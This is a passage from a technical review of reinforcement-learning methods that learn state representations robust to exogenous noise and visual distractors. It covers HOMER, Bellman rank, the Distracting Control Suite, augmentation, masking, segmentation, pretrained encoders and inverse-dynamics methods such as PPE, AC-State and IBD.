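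[T(s′ | s, a) / ρ(s′)] × [T(ξ′ | ξ) / ρ(ξ′)],

where ρ is the overall frequency. With fresh noise, the second factor is always 1 and the encoder can ignore ξ. HOMER then provably explores a block MDP with an amount of data that is polynomial in the number of true states. With lasting noise, the second factor varies, and the classifier improves if the encoder records ξ.

In the pond example, about two ducks change places between the two images of a real transition, while about ten differ between the images of a false one. A classifier that accepts a pair as real when at most five ducks differ is right 98% of the time without using any information about the path. To count the ducks that differ, the classifier needs a separate abstract state for every arrangement of ducks, and HOMER would then try to train over 10 million exploration policies instead of 10. Efroni and colleagues prove that abstract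 states are split in this way when the noise never changes during an episode.

They also tested HOMER on a "combination lock", where the agent chooses among ten actions at each step and most lead to a dead end. On a two-step lock without exogenous noise, HOMER learned to tell the states apart. When the researchers added 100 noise bits, each flipping with probability 0.1 per step, HOMER's accuracy dropped sharply. In a grid world with five drifting ellipses drawn over the image, its decoder was no better than a random one. Misra, Saran and colleagues likewise found that contrastive learning was especially prone to fail with exogenous noise.

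Gulati and Nemenman trace the failure to the source of the false examples. A fixed background is enough to identify examples from other videos, but it doesn't help with examples from other moments in the same video, which all share it. Switching to false examples from the same video was enough for the encoder to locate the dot under fixed noise about as well as one trained on the true positions. The largest remaining errors occurred when the noise lasted about as long as the video, and longer videos reduced them. The remedy assumes that each video shows a wide range of states, so it would help little with recordings in which the walker hardly moves.

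Two other approaches avoid storing the ducks but risk discarding too much. One-step inverse models, which predict the action between two consecutive observations, can merge states that the agent needs to distinguish in order to explore. Bisimulation can merge all states until the agent finds a reward.

### Bellman rank

Exogenous noise also affects Bellman rank, a standard measure of how learnable a problem is. Bellman rank is defined for a set of candidate value functions, each with the policy that follows from it. A candidate's Bellman error is the gap between the value it predicts and the reward plus the next predicted value. These errors form a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate, where each entry is the candidate's average error on the observations that the policy encounters. Bellman rank is the number of linearly independent rows in this table. When it is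 low, data from a few policies can be enough to rule out all the wrong candidates.

Efroni and colleagues construct an Ex-BMDP whose Bellman rank equals the number of noise states. At each step, one action keeps the agent on a good path and the other takes it off, and the agent earns 1 if it finishes on the good path and 0 otherwise. One of d equally likely pictures, all irrelevant to the task, hangs on the wall throughout the episode. For each picture i, policy i acts correctly except that it makes the wrong last move when it sees picture i. Its value function is correct except that it predicts 1 for the bad ending with picture i. Of these policies, only policy i reaches that ending, so the table of Bellman errors has 1/d along its diagonal and 0 everywhere else, and its rank is d. An algorithm that relies on low Bellman rank may have to try these policies one at a time.

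Each wrong policy in this example fails in only one episode out of d, so the mistakes hardly matter when d is large. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) gives an example in which every wrong policy falls short of the best by 1/8, however large d is. That example has three endogenous states and d noise variables, and the rank is at least d − 1.

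A high Bellman rank doesn't prove that a problem is hard. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes another measure, coverability. For each observation and action, take the highest probability with which any policy can produce that pair at a given step, then add up these probabilities. In an Ex-BMDP, the sum is at most the number of endogenous states times the number of actions, which is 40 for ten positions and four actions. Extra ducks divide each position's probability among more images but don't raise the total. This holds even for policies that react to the ducks, although such policies can make the walker's position correlate with the ducks' positions.

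When coverability is low, an existing algorithm called GOLF can learn from an amount of data that doesn't directly depend on the number of duck arrangements. The guarantee requires a set of candidate value functions in which applying the Bellman update to any candidate gives another member of the set. The paper gives no general way to construct such a set, and calls its result a "luckiness" guarantee.

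### The Distracting Control Suite

Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, measured how much distractors harm performance. They added three kinds of distractor, without changing the physics, to six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard benchmark with scores from 0 to 1,000.

- Real videos play in the background.
- The colours of all objects shift by random amounts.
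- The camera moves around the scene, tilts and changes its distance.

Each distractor can stay constant during an episode (static) or change smoothly (moving). The easy setting uses four videos, colour shifts of up to 10% of the range and camera angles of up to 9°. The medium setting doubles all three. The camera's position is exogenous noise, like the ducks, but it also changes how every relevant object looks.

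The baselines were SAC and QT-Opt, a Q-learning method for continuous actions. RAD and DrQ are two ways of training on randomly cropped images. These were the average scores after 500,000 steps in 2021:

| Agent | No distractors | Easy, static | Easy, moving | Medium, static | Medium, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
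| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

SAC with RAD had the best score on the clean tasks but lost about two thirds or more of that score in the easy setting. In the medium setting, with moving distractors, the agents barely outperformed a "blind" agent whose camera pointed away from the robot. Combining distractors did more harm than their separate effects would suggest. When each distractor was applied separately in the same setting, QT-Opt with RAD kept 52% of its clean score with camera changes, 91% with colour changes and 83% with background videos. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 39% with all three, but it kept 13%.

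These scores are now out of date. In 2026, Freed and colleagues compared new results with the easy, moving scores from 2021, testing their agents on background videos they had not seen in training. VIBES averaged 701 and DreamerV3 averaged 277. When they gave VIBES a reconstruction objective and kept the rest of its architecture, its average fell to 417, although the score for a running cheetah hardly changed and the score for a walking robot rose from 574 to 639.

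Lasting noise is not always harder to handle in practice. Luo and colleagues found that greyscale background videos added little difficulty for the agents they compared, while Gaussian noise on the pixels remained challenging. One likely reason is that noise over the whole image obscures the robot, so the encoder struggles to find the relevant detail even when training doesn't encourage it to store the noise.

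## Assumptions about images: augmentation, masks and segmentation

A designer who knows something about a task's images can build that knowledge into training, so that the encoder is less likely to store the background. The simplest assumptions are about which changes to an image leave the best action unchanged, how many pixels matter, or which objects those pixels belong to. Each assumption handles some distractors and fails on others.

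### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training an agent on altered copies of its observations. DrQ, one of the cropping methods in the 2021 results, moves each image by up to four pixels in a random direction and keeps the action and reward the same. It assumes that

Q(shifted image, a) = Q(image, a).

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) compared DrQ with plain SAC on six control tasks. Without distractors, DrQ averaged 891 out of 1,000 and SAC 642. When random videos replaced the whole background, including the floor, the averages fell to 179 for DrQ and 175 for SAC. DrQ's shifted copies still show the original background, so the agent never learns that the background can change.

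SVEA (stabilized value estimation under augmentation) makes a stronger assumption. It blends each image o with a random photograph x,

δ(o) = 0.5o + 0.5x,

and trains the Q-function to give the blended image the same value as the original. Both estimates move towards one target, r + γQ(s′, a′), which SVEA computes from the unaltered next image so that the target doesn't fluctuate with the photographs. In the same comparison, SVEA averaged 875 without distractors and 481 with the video backgrounds. The photographs don't prepare it for a moving camera.

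*DeGuV* (2025) notes that augmentation slows learning, because the altered copies enlarge the set of observations the agent has to handle. World models are especially sensitive, because an error in encoding one image can grow as the model predicts further ahead. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) measured this with TD-MPC2, an agent that plans inside a world model without reconstructing images. On two control tasks with unseen distractors, the agent averaged 690 when trained with random shifts alone. Blending photographs into every training image lowered the average to 399, but blending them into half the images raised it to 822. On two robot manipulation tasks with more severe distractors, blending every image did better than shifts alone, and blending half was again best.

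VIGOR also trains the world model to make the same predictions from altered and unaltered images. Across six control tasks and seven types of distraction, its average score was 778, compared with 726 for SVEA and 626 for a newer version of DrQ. Unseen camera rotations remained difficult.

Altering colours is less reliable. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find a named object, such as a bed, in five simulated houses. They then changed the houses' appearance without moving the walls or furniture. A PPO agent's success rate fell from 93% to 29% when everything about the appearance changed at once. Randomly changing brightness, contrast and colour during training raised the success rate in the changed houses only to 34%, and the researchers found no reliable benefit. One likely reason is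 that these changes alter the whole picture in the same way and leave the patterns on walls and floors intact.

Augmentation has also helped physical robots. In *Augmentron* (2026), replacing half of the real training data with augmented data raised the success rate among unfamiliar distractors from 18.0% to 45.3%, with 150 trials each. It also raised success in familiar conditions, from 66.7% to 76.7%.

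### Masks learned from reward

MaDi (short for "masking distractions") assumes that the agent can darken irrelevant pixels without losing useful information. It adds a small network, the Masker, in front of the usual SAC agent.

1. The Masker gives each pixel in the last three frames a number between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the pixel by that number. A low number makes the pixel dark.
2. The agent chooses an action from the masked frames, carries it out and stores the unmasked frames with the action and reward.
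3. It draws 128 stored transitions and, on every second step, uses them to update its policy.
4. It adds a copy of each drawn image with a photograph blended in, as in SVEA.
5. It masks both versions, estimates their Q-values and measures how far these are from the target. This error updates the Q-function, the encoder and the Masker together.

The Masker has no training objective of its own and learns from the error in the Q-estimates. Hiding the robot makes the estimates worse and raises this error. If the Masker leaves the background visible, the photographs make the input vary while the target stays the same. For example, blending in photographs might make a background pixel with brightness 0.2 vary between 0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying by a mask value of 0.1 narrows that range to between 0.01 and 0.06, so the Q-function's input contains much less irrelevant variation.

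Grooten and colleagues' results show that the photographs matter, although the researchers write that the reward alone is enough to train the masks. On the video backgrounds, MaDi averaged 664 with the photographs and 183 without them, hardly more than the 175 of plain SAC.

Their formal definition of a distraction also has a gap. It counts a pixel as a distraction if the pixel could take any value without changing the best policy or its Q-values, and they infer that the agent can safely mask all such pixels. But a robot arm covers many pixels, and changing any one of them leaves the arm visible. Each pixel could therefore count as a distraction, although masking all of them would hide the arm. Training normally prevents this because hiding the arm would make the Q-estimates less accurate. With a different augmentation, however, the Masker occasionally turned the whole image black.

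SGQN (saliency-guided Q-networks) finds relevant pixels by calculating the gradient ∂Q/∂p, which measures how strongly the Q-function responds to each pixel p. It treats the top few per cent as relevant and trains an extra part of the network to predict where they are. The designer sets the percentage, which was 5% for large robots and 2% for small ones in the SGQN experiments, or about 350 and 140 pixels of an 84 × 84 image.

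Grooten and colleagues trained all their agents for 500,000 steps without distractors, then tested them on the Distracting Control Suite at intensity 0.1. These are averages over five runs:

| Task | SAC | DrQ | SVEA | SGQN | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 112 | 177 | 105 | **529** | 477 |
| Cartpole, balance | 310 | 237 | 278 | 358 | **377** |
| Cartpole, swing up | 146 | 158 | 219 | **283** | 252 |
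| Finger, spin | 28 | 55 | 137 | **386** | 211 |
| Walker, stand | 353 | 727 | **871** | 641 | 866 |
| Walker, walk | 220 | 429 | 568 | **642** | 570 |
| Average | 195 | 297 | 363 | **473** | 459 |

No method scores best on every task. MaDi differed significantly from the best other method only on the finger task. Distractors explain little of SGQN's low score on the standing task, since it averaged only 694 there without them.

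The ranking also depends on the distractor. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for five tasks. SVEA averaged 889 and SGQN 845 when the robot and its surroundings changed colour, but with difficult video backgrounds SVEA averaged 470 and SGQN 748. The paper's own method, T2RD, separates an image's content from its style and uses two kinds of augmentation. It averaged 924 with the colour changes but 703 with the videos, below SGQN.

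Both kinds of mask are vulnerable to a feature that correlates with reward by accident. In the maze with painted walls, the Q-function would respond strongly to the wall colour, so SGQN would mark it as relevant, and nothing would train MaDi to darken it.

Distractors that resemble the target may cause trouble too. Grooten and colleagues tested MaDi on a real robot arm that had to bring its camera close to a red dot on a screen. With videos playing behind the dot, MaDi's reward near the end of an episode was 0.74 per step, compared with 0.47 for SVEA. But the researchers' program calculated the reward by detecting red pixels, so they chose videos without strong reds and did not test whether the mask would ignore a red distractor.

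### Reconstructing only the relevant objects

Segmentation Dreamer, introduced in *Make the Pertinent Salient* (Kim, Lanier and colleagues, 2024), uses a person's knowledge of the task more directly. It assumes that someone can identify the relevant objects in an image. Before training the agent, the method adapts a general segmentation model, which assigns pixels to objects, using one, five or ten labelled images.

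1. The encoder receives a stored sequence of complete images, including any distractors, and the world model turns them into latent states.
2. The segmentation model marks the relevant pixels. The program blackens all the others, and the result is the target picture.
3. One decoder reconstructs the target picture from the latent state. A second decoder predicts which pixels the segmentation model marked.
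4. The program looks for pixels that the second decoder considers relevant but the segmentation model left out. It ignores the reconstruction error there, because the segmentation model has probably missed part of an object.
5. The remaining error updates the encoder and the world model, together with errors in predicting rewards, episode endings and the next latent state. The second decoder's error updates only that decoder.
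6. The policy trains on sequences that the world model generates, as in Dreamer.

This makes storing a distractor less useful to the encoder. In the earlier example of an autoencoder with one bit of storage, if the useless patch is black in the target image, storing the patch no longer reduces the error, so the best autoencoder stores the state instead.

Kim and colleagues trained agents on six control tasks with driving videos in the background and tested them with new videos. Plain Dreamer failed on all six. With a single labelled image, Segmentation Dreamer scored 674 on average. Without step 4, the average was about 563, because the segmentation model often missed parts of the robot and the world model learned to omit them too. Another version, which gave the agent segmented images as input, averaged 578. In that version, a bad segmentation hides part of the robot from the agent, whereas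 Segmentation Dreamer needs no segmentation after training.

The person who marks the relevant parts of an image can also be wrong about what matters. In a task with a running cheetah, Kim and colleagues at first marked only the animal's body as relevant, and the agent did worse than a Dreamer agent trained without distractors. The cheetah's movement depends on its contact with the ground, and adding the ground to the mask closed much of the gap.

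Other failures would be harder to correct. The segmentation model can confuse a distractor with a relevant object that looks similar. A relevant object's colour and texture remain in the target picture, so training still encourages the encoder to store them. In driving, almost anything can become an obstacle, so nobody can list the relevant objects in advance.

### Encoders trained on other images

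A designer can also use an encoder already trained on a large collection of images. This assumes that features useful for describing ordinary pictures will also separate a task from its distractors.

In *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) found little support for this on simulated walking and maze tasks. Their agents learned from a million recorded steps per dataset by behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions. Training the encoder and policy together worked best overall. Pretraining with a one-step inverse model matched joint training on the walking tasks, while an autoencoder and the pretrained vision model DINO did worse. DINO may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had to pad images from 64 × 64 pixels to 224 × 224.

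In a test of what each encoder had kept, those from cloning and inverse models gave the worst reconstructions of the image but the best of the robot's state. When the distractors moved, agents that learned from images still did much worse than agents that received the true state.

With only 20 expert recordings, agents did perform better if their encoders were first trained on a large set of recordings of mixed quality, especially when there were distractors. Adding the mixed recordings to the cloning data made agents worse, presumably because they also copied the bad actions.

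Newer results are more favourable, but they depend on the encoder and on how much the images change. In the simulated houses, an agent with DINOv2, DINO's successor, succeeded 66% of the time after all the changes. The PPO agent that trained its own encoder succeeded 29% of the time. An image version of JEPA reached 39%, and a model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images reached 26%. TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 reached 80%. New walls, floors and ceilings caused most of the remaining failures, while added clutter had almost no effect on any agent.

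*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that pretrained encoders did worse than an ordinary convolutional network when a tabletop scene changed modestly. In a driving task, however, an agent with the convolutional network lost 79% of its return under weak changes and 87% under strong ones, while an agent with an unmodified DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%.

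Pretrained features may still need filtering. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) found that planning directly on DINO features was not robust to new backgrounds and distractors. Adding a second encoder, trained to keep only what matters for control, eliminated the average drop in performance. With a vision encoder trained from scratch, the same method's performance fell 29.4%.

Object-centric encoders divide an image into a few parts before passing it to the policy. In *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) used DINOv2 to turn each image into 196 feature vectors, then grouped these into ten "slots". Each slot tends to represent one object or region, so the policy can learn to ignore those that hold distractors. This worked better than standard encoders under severe changes of lighting, texture and clutter. On a real robot, slots pretrained on robot videos gave a success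 rate of 56%, about the same as an ordinary image-recognition network and well above the other encoders. The approach assumes there are enough slots for the objects. In very cluttered scenes, several objects can share one slot, which mixes relevant and irrelevant detail again.

### Knowing the distractors in advance

One objection to these methods is that they encode what the tester already knows about the distractors. Blending in photographs specifically prepares an agent for video backgrounds. When Grooten and colleagues used a random image filter instead, MaDi's average score on the difficult video backgrounds dropped from 664 to 156. Another augmentation raised it to 751 but required knowledge of the environment's colours to set up. SGQN requires a rough estimate of the robot's size, and Segmentation Dreamer requires a list of objects. A high score may therefore reflect how well the designer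 guessed the test conditions more than what the agent learned.

All learning needs some assumption. More data from the maze with painted walls would not give the agent a reason to follow the sign rather than the wall colour, but repainting the walls at random during training would. The same augmentation would destroy the useful cue in a maze where the sign itself is a colour, so the designer has to know the task to decide whether to use it.

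This reply justifies making an assumption, but it doesn't justify testing that assumption only on distractors that fit it. VIGOR does somewhat better in this respect, since it remained robust on three tasks with each of three quite different augmentations. However, none of them imitates a rotating camera, and VIGOR still has trouble with camera rotation.

Agents can also learn from distractors present during training, as VIBES does without augmentation. But in preliminary experiments by Grooten and colleagues, every method they tried did poorly when trained directly on video backgrounds.

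## Representations that keep what the agent's actions affect

Masks and augmentation depend on what a designer knows about the images. The agent's record of its own actions is another source of information. If an observation helps to reveal an earlier action, it must contain something that the action changed. On the path beside the pond, a step to the left changes the walker's position but doesn't affect the ducks, so the ducks don't help reveal which way the walker stepped. An encoder that keeps only what reveals past actions should therefore keep the position and drop the ducks.

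This reasoning depends on the walker choosing its steps without regard to the ducks. If the walker steps left whenever the ducks take off, their movement does reveal its action.

### Predicting the last action

A one-step inverse model trains the encoder φ by minimizing the average of

−ln f(a | φ(x), φ(x′)),

where a is the action the agent took between the observations x and x′, and f is the probability that the model gives to it. Some curiosity-driven agents use encoders of this kind. They filter out ducks, but Efroni and colleagues prove that they can also merge places the agent needs to tell apart, even in a fully deterministic world.

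Suppose the walker starts at a fork and makes two moves. Left leads to a bridge and right leads to a hill. From the bridge, left leads to an island and right to a boathouse. From the hill, left leads to a tower and right to the same boathouse. The island and the tower are only reached by moving left, and the boathouse only by moving right, so the model can still predict the second move if the encoder gives the island and the tower the same code. The same can happen to any two states that never follow the same earlier state, because predicting the move never requires telling them apart.

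The merger can limit exploration. An agent that learns one policy for each code, as HOMER does, will learn a single policy for reaching "the island or the tower". If the policy is deterministic, it always ends at the same one. If that is the island, the agent stops visiting the tower and never finds out what lies beyond it.

### Predicting the whole path

Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts all the earlier actions together. A path is a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance and carries out regardless of what it observes.

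1. Begin with the empty path.
2. Extend every path kept so far by every possible action.
3. Pick one of the n extended paths at random, follow it from the start, and store the final observation with the path's number. Repeat this many times.
4. Train a classifier to estimate, from the final observation, the probability that each path produced it.
5. For every pair of paths, average the absolute difference between their two probabilities over the stored observations. If the average is at most 5/(8n), drop one of the two, because they lead to the same state.
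6. Go back to step 2 for the next time step.

In the example, the first move leaves two paths, L and R, and extending them gives four. A perfect classifier would produce these probabilities:

| Final observation | How often | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Boathouse | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tower | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier always gives LR and RR the same probability, so PPE drops RR. The probabilities for LL and RL differ by 1 at the island and by 1 at the tower, so their average difference is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This is above the threshold of 5/32 (about 0.16), so PPE keeps both. It ends with three paths, one for each place, and the classifier also serves as an encoder that assigns each observation to its most likely path.

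The ducks drop out because the walker ignores them while following a path. Their arrangement ξ then has the same distribution after every path, and the probability of an observation x splits into three factors:

P(x | path) = q(x | s, ξ) P(s | path) P(ξ)

When Bayes' rule compares the paths, the first and last factors cancel:

P(path | x) = P(s | path) / Σ P(s | path′)

The sum runs over all the extended paths. The best classifier therefore depends only on the endogenous state s. The cancellation would fail if the walker reacted to the ducks, so PPE explores with fixed sequences of actions.

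The number of episodes PPE needs is

O((SA)² H log(|F|/δ)),

where S is the number of endogenous states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, |F| the number of candidate classifiers and δ the acceptable probability of failure. (The full theorem has S, A and H inside the logarithm too.) With ten positions and four actions, (SA)² is 1,600. If every arrangement of the 20 ducks counted as a separate state, it would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁵.

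The guarantee requires nearly deterministic dynamics. For each state and action, the transition probabilities may differ from those of some deterministic world by at most 1/(4SH) in total. If a move goes wrong with probability p, the total difference is 2p, so p can be at most 1/(8SH). With ten positions (S = 10) and 20 steps (H = 20), that allows one slip in 1,600 moves. Efroni and colleagues argue that near-deterministic dynamics are common in robotics, but a robot whose wheels slip once in 100 moves would exceed this limit by a factor of 16.

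The combination lock used to test PPE was designed to include the island-and-tower problem. It has two routes of good states that never share a predecessor, one leading to a reward of 1 and the other to a decoy reward of 0.1. With ten actions per step, a random sequence opens a 40-step lock with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps within 500,000 episodes. PPO with an exploration bonus solved only the 5- and 10-step locks. PPO alone, HOMER, a bisimulation method and a variant of HOMER with a one-step inverse model solved none. On a two-step lock, the one-step inverse model failed to learn a good encoder even without noise. Adding 100 noise bits lowered its accuracy only slightly, as one would expect of a method that filters noise but merges states.

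In the 7 × 7 grid world with drifting ellipses, PPE made no harmful mergers once it had 200,000 episodes for each time step, which is a lot of experience for such a small grid. With 500,000, it still treated 56 pairs of equivalent paths as different, out of roughly 200,000 pairs, which wastes some exploration but does no other harm. The learned model was good enough to plan the best route.

### Looking several steps ahead

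PPE needs every episode to begin in the same place, and it learns a separate encoder for each time step. AC-State, which Lamb and colleagues proposed in 2022, does without both. It uses a multi-step inverse model, which predicts the first action between two observations k steps apart. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, write its loss as the lowest value, over all classifiers f, of

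E[−ln f(aₜ | φ(xₜ), φ(xₜ₊ₖ), k)],

with k drawn at random from 1 to K. Among the encoders that minimize this loss, AC-State picks one with the fewest codes, so an encoder that also records the ducks loses to one that doesn't.

The designer has to choose K. Let D be the number of steps on the shortest path between the two endogenous states that are farthest apart. Levine and colleagues show that K = D isn't always enough, contrary to the original analysis. Their four-state counterexample is much like a house with a hall, kitchen, pantry and porch. From the hall, going left takes the agent through the kitchen and the pantry and back to the hall, whatever it does on the way. Going right takes it to the porch and then straight back. The agent needs three steps to get from the porch through the hall and kitchen to the pantry, and no two states are farther apart, so D = 3.

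| Steps after the hall | If the agent went left | If the agent went right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitchen | Porch |
| 2 | Pantry | Hall |
| 3 | Hall | Kitchen or porch |
| 4 | Kitchen or porch | Hall or pantry |

The encoder must separate two rooms only if they appear on opposite sides of the same row. The pantry and the porch first appear on opposite sides in the fourth row, so with K = 3, AC-State will give them the same code, even though the agent can choose which of the two it ends up in.

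Levine and colleagues prove that if any look-ahead can separate all the states, K = 2D² + D is enough, which is 210 steps for D = 10. They also construct worlds in which AC-State fails for any K below roughly D²/2, so the K needed in the worst case does grow quadratically with D.

In some environments, no look-ahead is long enough to make the encoder separate every state. An agent on a chessboard that must move one square up, down or sideways at every step alternates between black and white squares. After a given number of steps from a given start, all the squares it could be on therefore have the same colour. The inverse model never needs to distinguish a black square from a white one, so the encoder can merge them without making the model's predictions worse. This can happen in any periodic environment, where the agent can return to a state only after a multiple of some fixed number of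 steps.

Levine and colleagues' method, ACDF, adds a forward model g that predicts the next code from the current code and action. Its loss is the AC-State loss plus the lowest value, over all g, of

E[−ln g(φ(xₜ₊₁) | φ(xₜ), aₜ)].

If the encoder merges a black square with a white one, the same code and action will usually lead to two different next codes, and the forward model g cannot predict which. The extra loss makes the encoder keep the squares apart. If the two squares never lead to different codes, the alternation is independent of the agent's choices, and an encoder can treat it as noise. ACDF still needs a long look-ahead, with a K of about D²/4 in the worst case. In the house, for example, the pantry and the porch both lead to the hall, so merging them doesn't make the next code harder to predict, and only a larger K separates them.

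The experiments used images of nine mazes, with the agent in one and other moving figures in the rest. In ordinary mazes, both methods learned an encoder good enough for planning in all 20 training runs. In periodic mazes, AC-State succeeded in one run out of 20 and ACDF in 19. Levine and colleagues describe the failures as edge cases, because AC-State works with K = D if there is at least one state in which the agent can stay put. Agents that can stand still or bump into a wall usually have such a state.

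AC-State and ACDF have guarantees only for unlimited data. STEEL, introduced by Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory*, has a finite-sample guarantee and doesn't need resets. It keeps repeating a short sequence of actions. Because the endogenous state changes deterministically and has finitely many values, the agent eventually enters a cycle, where it can collect many observations of each state.

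Consecutive observations would show nearly the same ducks, so STEEL waits between samples. The wait depends on the mixing time, which is the number of steps until the noise is nearly independent of its starting state. By the standard definition, the mixing time is four steps for a single duck that switches with probability 0.1 at each step, and at most eleven for twenty such ducks. Slow noise, such as the seasons, would make the wait very long. The amount of data STEEL needs is polynomial in the number of endogenous states and grows at most linearly with the mixing time, for which the designer must supply an upper limit. Beyond the proof, the only evidence so far comes from two toy problems.

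### Learning from video without actions

All these methods need a record of the actions, which most videos lack. Misra and colleagues prove that learning from videos without this record can be exponentially harder.

Their proof amounts to a puzzle about d lights, each on or off at random, one of which the agent controls. That light ends up on if the agent's choice matches its current setting and off otherwise, and the agent earns 1 if it ends up on. Each of the other lights keeps its setting with probability 2/3 and flips with probability 1/3. The videos were recorded with actions chosen at random, in proportions that made the controlled light also keep its setting two thirds of the time. The videos therefore look the same whichever light the agent controls, so more of them won't help identify it.

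An encoder trained on these videos has to keep the settings of all the lights, because any one of them could be the agent's. For 20 lights it needs more than a million codes, though two would be enough if the agent's light were known. An encoder that kept only one light would keep the right one in one case out of 20, and in the others the agent would earn 0.5 on average instead of 1. Encoders between these two extremes lose less return. The proof guarantees only that an encoder with half the full number of codes loses at least 1/80 in some case, so it establishes the need for exponentially many codes only for agents that must come very close to the best return.

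The theorem also assumes that the agent can't change the encoder afterwards and sees the world only through it. An agent that could look at the lights directly would soon discover which one responded to its actions.

Misra and colleagues' experiments in a grid world and the shooting game ViZDoom are consistent with this. They tested the video-only encoders alongside ACRO, which trains a multi-step inverse model on recordings that include the actions. ACRO did best on every task. The noise was coloured diamonds drifting over the image. As the researchers added or enlarged diamonds, the forward-modelling encoder's performance fell much faster than ACRO's. When the diamonds instead changed at random in every frame, both methods kept working and declined only slightly as the number of diamonds rose.

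Robotics researchers have tried to infer the missing action labels. A latent action model compresses the change between two consecutive frames into a short code, the latent action. A forward model then has to reconstruct the second frame from the first frame and the code. Researchers hope the code will represent the robot's action, so that it can replace the missing label when they train other models. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain why it often represents something else. The forward model must reconstruct the new background as well as the robot's new position, and because the first frame doesn't contain the new background, that information can only come through the code. For linear models, they prove that if the noise varies in every direction of the observation space, every code that minimizes the reconstruction error contains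 some noise from the second frame.

One test of LAPA, a published latent action model, used real robot videos and altered copies in which a simulated robot of another type made the same movements. The code was computed from an original first frame and an altered second frame, and the forward model was then used to reconstruct the original second frame. A code that held only the action would have produced the original robot, but the output looked like the altered one. The reconstruction was 7.3 decibels worse than normal when compared with the original frame, or roughly five times the squared error, but only 1.9 decibels worse when compared with the altered frame. The test shows that the code copies the appearance of the next frame. It is weaker evidence about ordinary background movement, because robots don't normally change type between frames.

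Lee and colleagues analyse three remedies. The first replaces raw pixels with features from an encoder that responds little to the background, such as DINOv2. The second records the same movement against two backgrounds and uses the code from one recording to reconstruct the other. The third trains the code to predict something the background doesn't affect, such as a few true action labels. All three helped in tests, including some with nonlinear models, but each adds information that the plain video lacks, as one would expect from the puzzle with the lights.

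Videos of two agents with different habits can also supply that information. CRAFT, introduced in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025), relies on controllable features behaving differently in the two sets of videos and uncontrollable ones behaving the same. Suppose that agent A goes left at the fork 80% of the time and agent B 30%. A classifier then predicts, from the frame after the fork, which agent's video the frame came from. It does best by answering A at the bridge and B on the hill, which identifies the agent only 75% of the time but separates the bridge from the hill perfectly. The ducks don't improve its predictions because both agents saw the same kinds of ducks.

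The full algorithm, CRAFT, groups pairs of consecutive frames by how likely each agent was to produce them. There is a proven bound on how much data it needs, but the proof assumes that the agents behave differently in every state, that neither reacts to the noise, and that the noise follows the same pattern in both datasets. If A's videos were from summer and B's from winter, for example, the classifier could tell them apart by the trees. Levine and colleagues have tested CRAFT on one toy problem.

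### Distractors that vary with the actions

Recorded actions can also mislead if something else influenced both the actions and the distractors. Suppose a bell by the pond makes the ducks take off and the walker turn left. The ducks' flight then predicts the walker's turn, although the walker has no effect on the ducks.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) gives a simple mathematical example. A hidden cause C has variance 1. The action is a = C + noise, the distractor is d = C + noise, and the controllable variable is s′ = βa + noise. If β is 1, the first two noise terms have variance 0.1 and the third has variance 1, the distractor accounts for 83% of the variance in the action and the controllable variable for only 52%. Any method that ranks variables by how well they match the action will rank the distractor higher.

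If the agent instead chooses its actions at random, C no longer influences the action. The distractor is then unrelated to the action, while s′ still depends on it. Liu and colleagues base a test on this difference, called Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), for agents whose observations are lists of separate measurements.

1. Record 80 runs of 200 steps in which the agent makes wave-like movements that depend weakly on what it observes.
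2. Record 80 more runs from the same starting conditions with completely random actions.
3. For each measurement and each run, calculate the average size of its change over 1, 5 and 10 steps.
4. Test whether these averages differ between the two sets of runs, with a correction for making many comparisons.
5. Keep the measurements that differ, remove the rest, and train the agent as usual.

The recordings take 32,000 steps, and the training that follows takes 300,000. Liu and colleagues added between 6 and 100 distractors to six simulated control tasks. Many of the distractors imitated the statistics of real joint measurements or drifted in step with the agent's progress. In 11 of 12 settings, agents trained on the inputs IBD selected matched agents that received only the true measurements. A match means little on the hopping task, where both averaged 6 out of 1,000.

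The largest gap appeared in a reaching task with six true measurements and 50 distractors. An agent given all 56 averaged 12, while one given IBD's selection averaged 929. A third agent averaged 28 using the six measurements that a multi-step inverse model found most useful for inferring past actions. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the two distractors among the six. But because the selection was limited to six, including two distractors also excluded two true measurements, which may have hurt performance more.

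In a separate experiment, a hidden process pushed the agent's actions and drove 12 extra distractors. The scores below measure how well each method picked out the true measurements, with 1 for a perfect selection:

| Method | No hidden influence | Hidden process affects both |
|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.934 | 0.949 |
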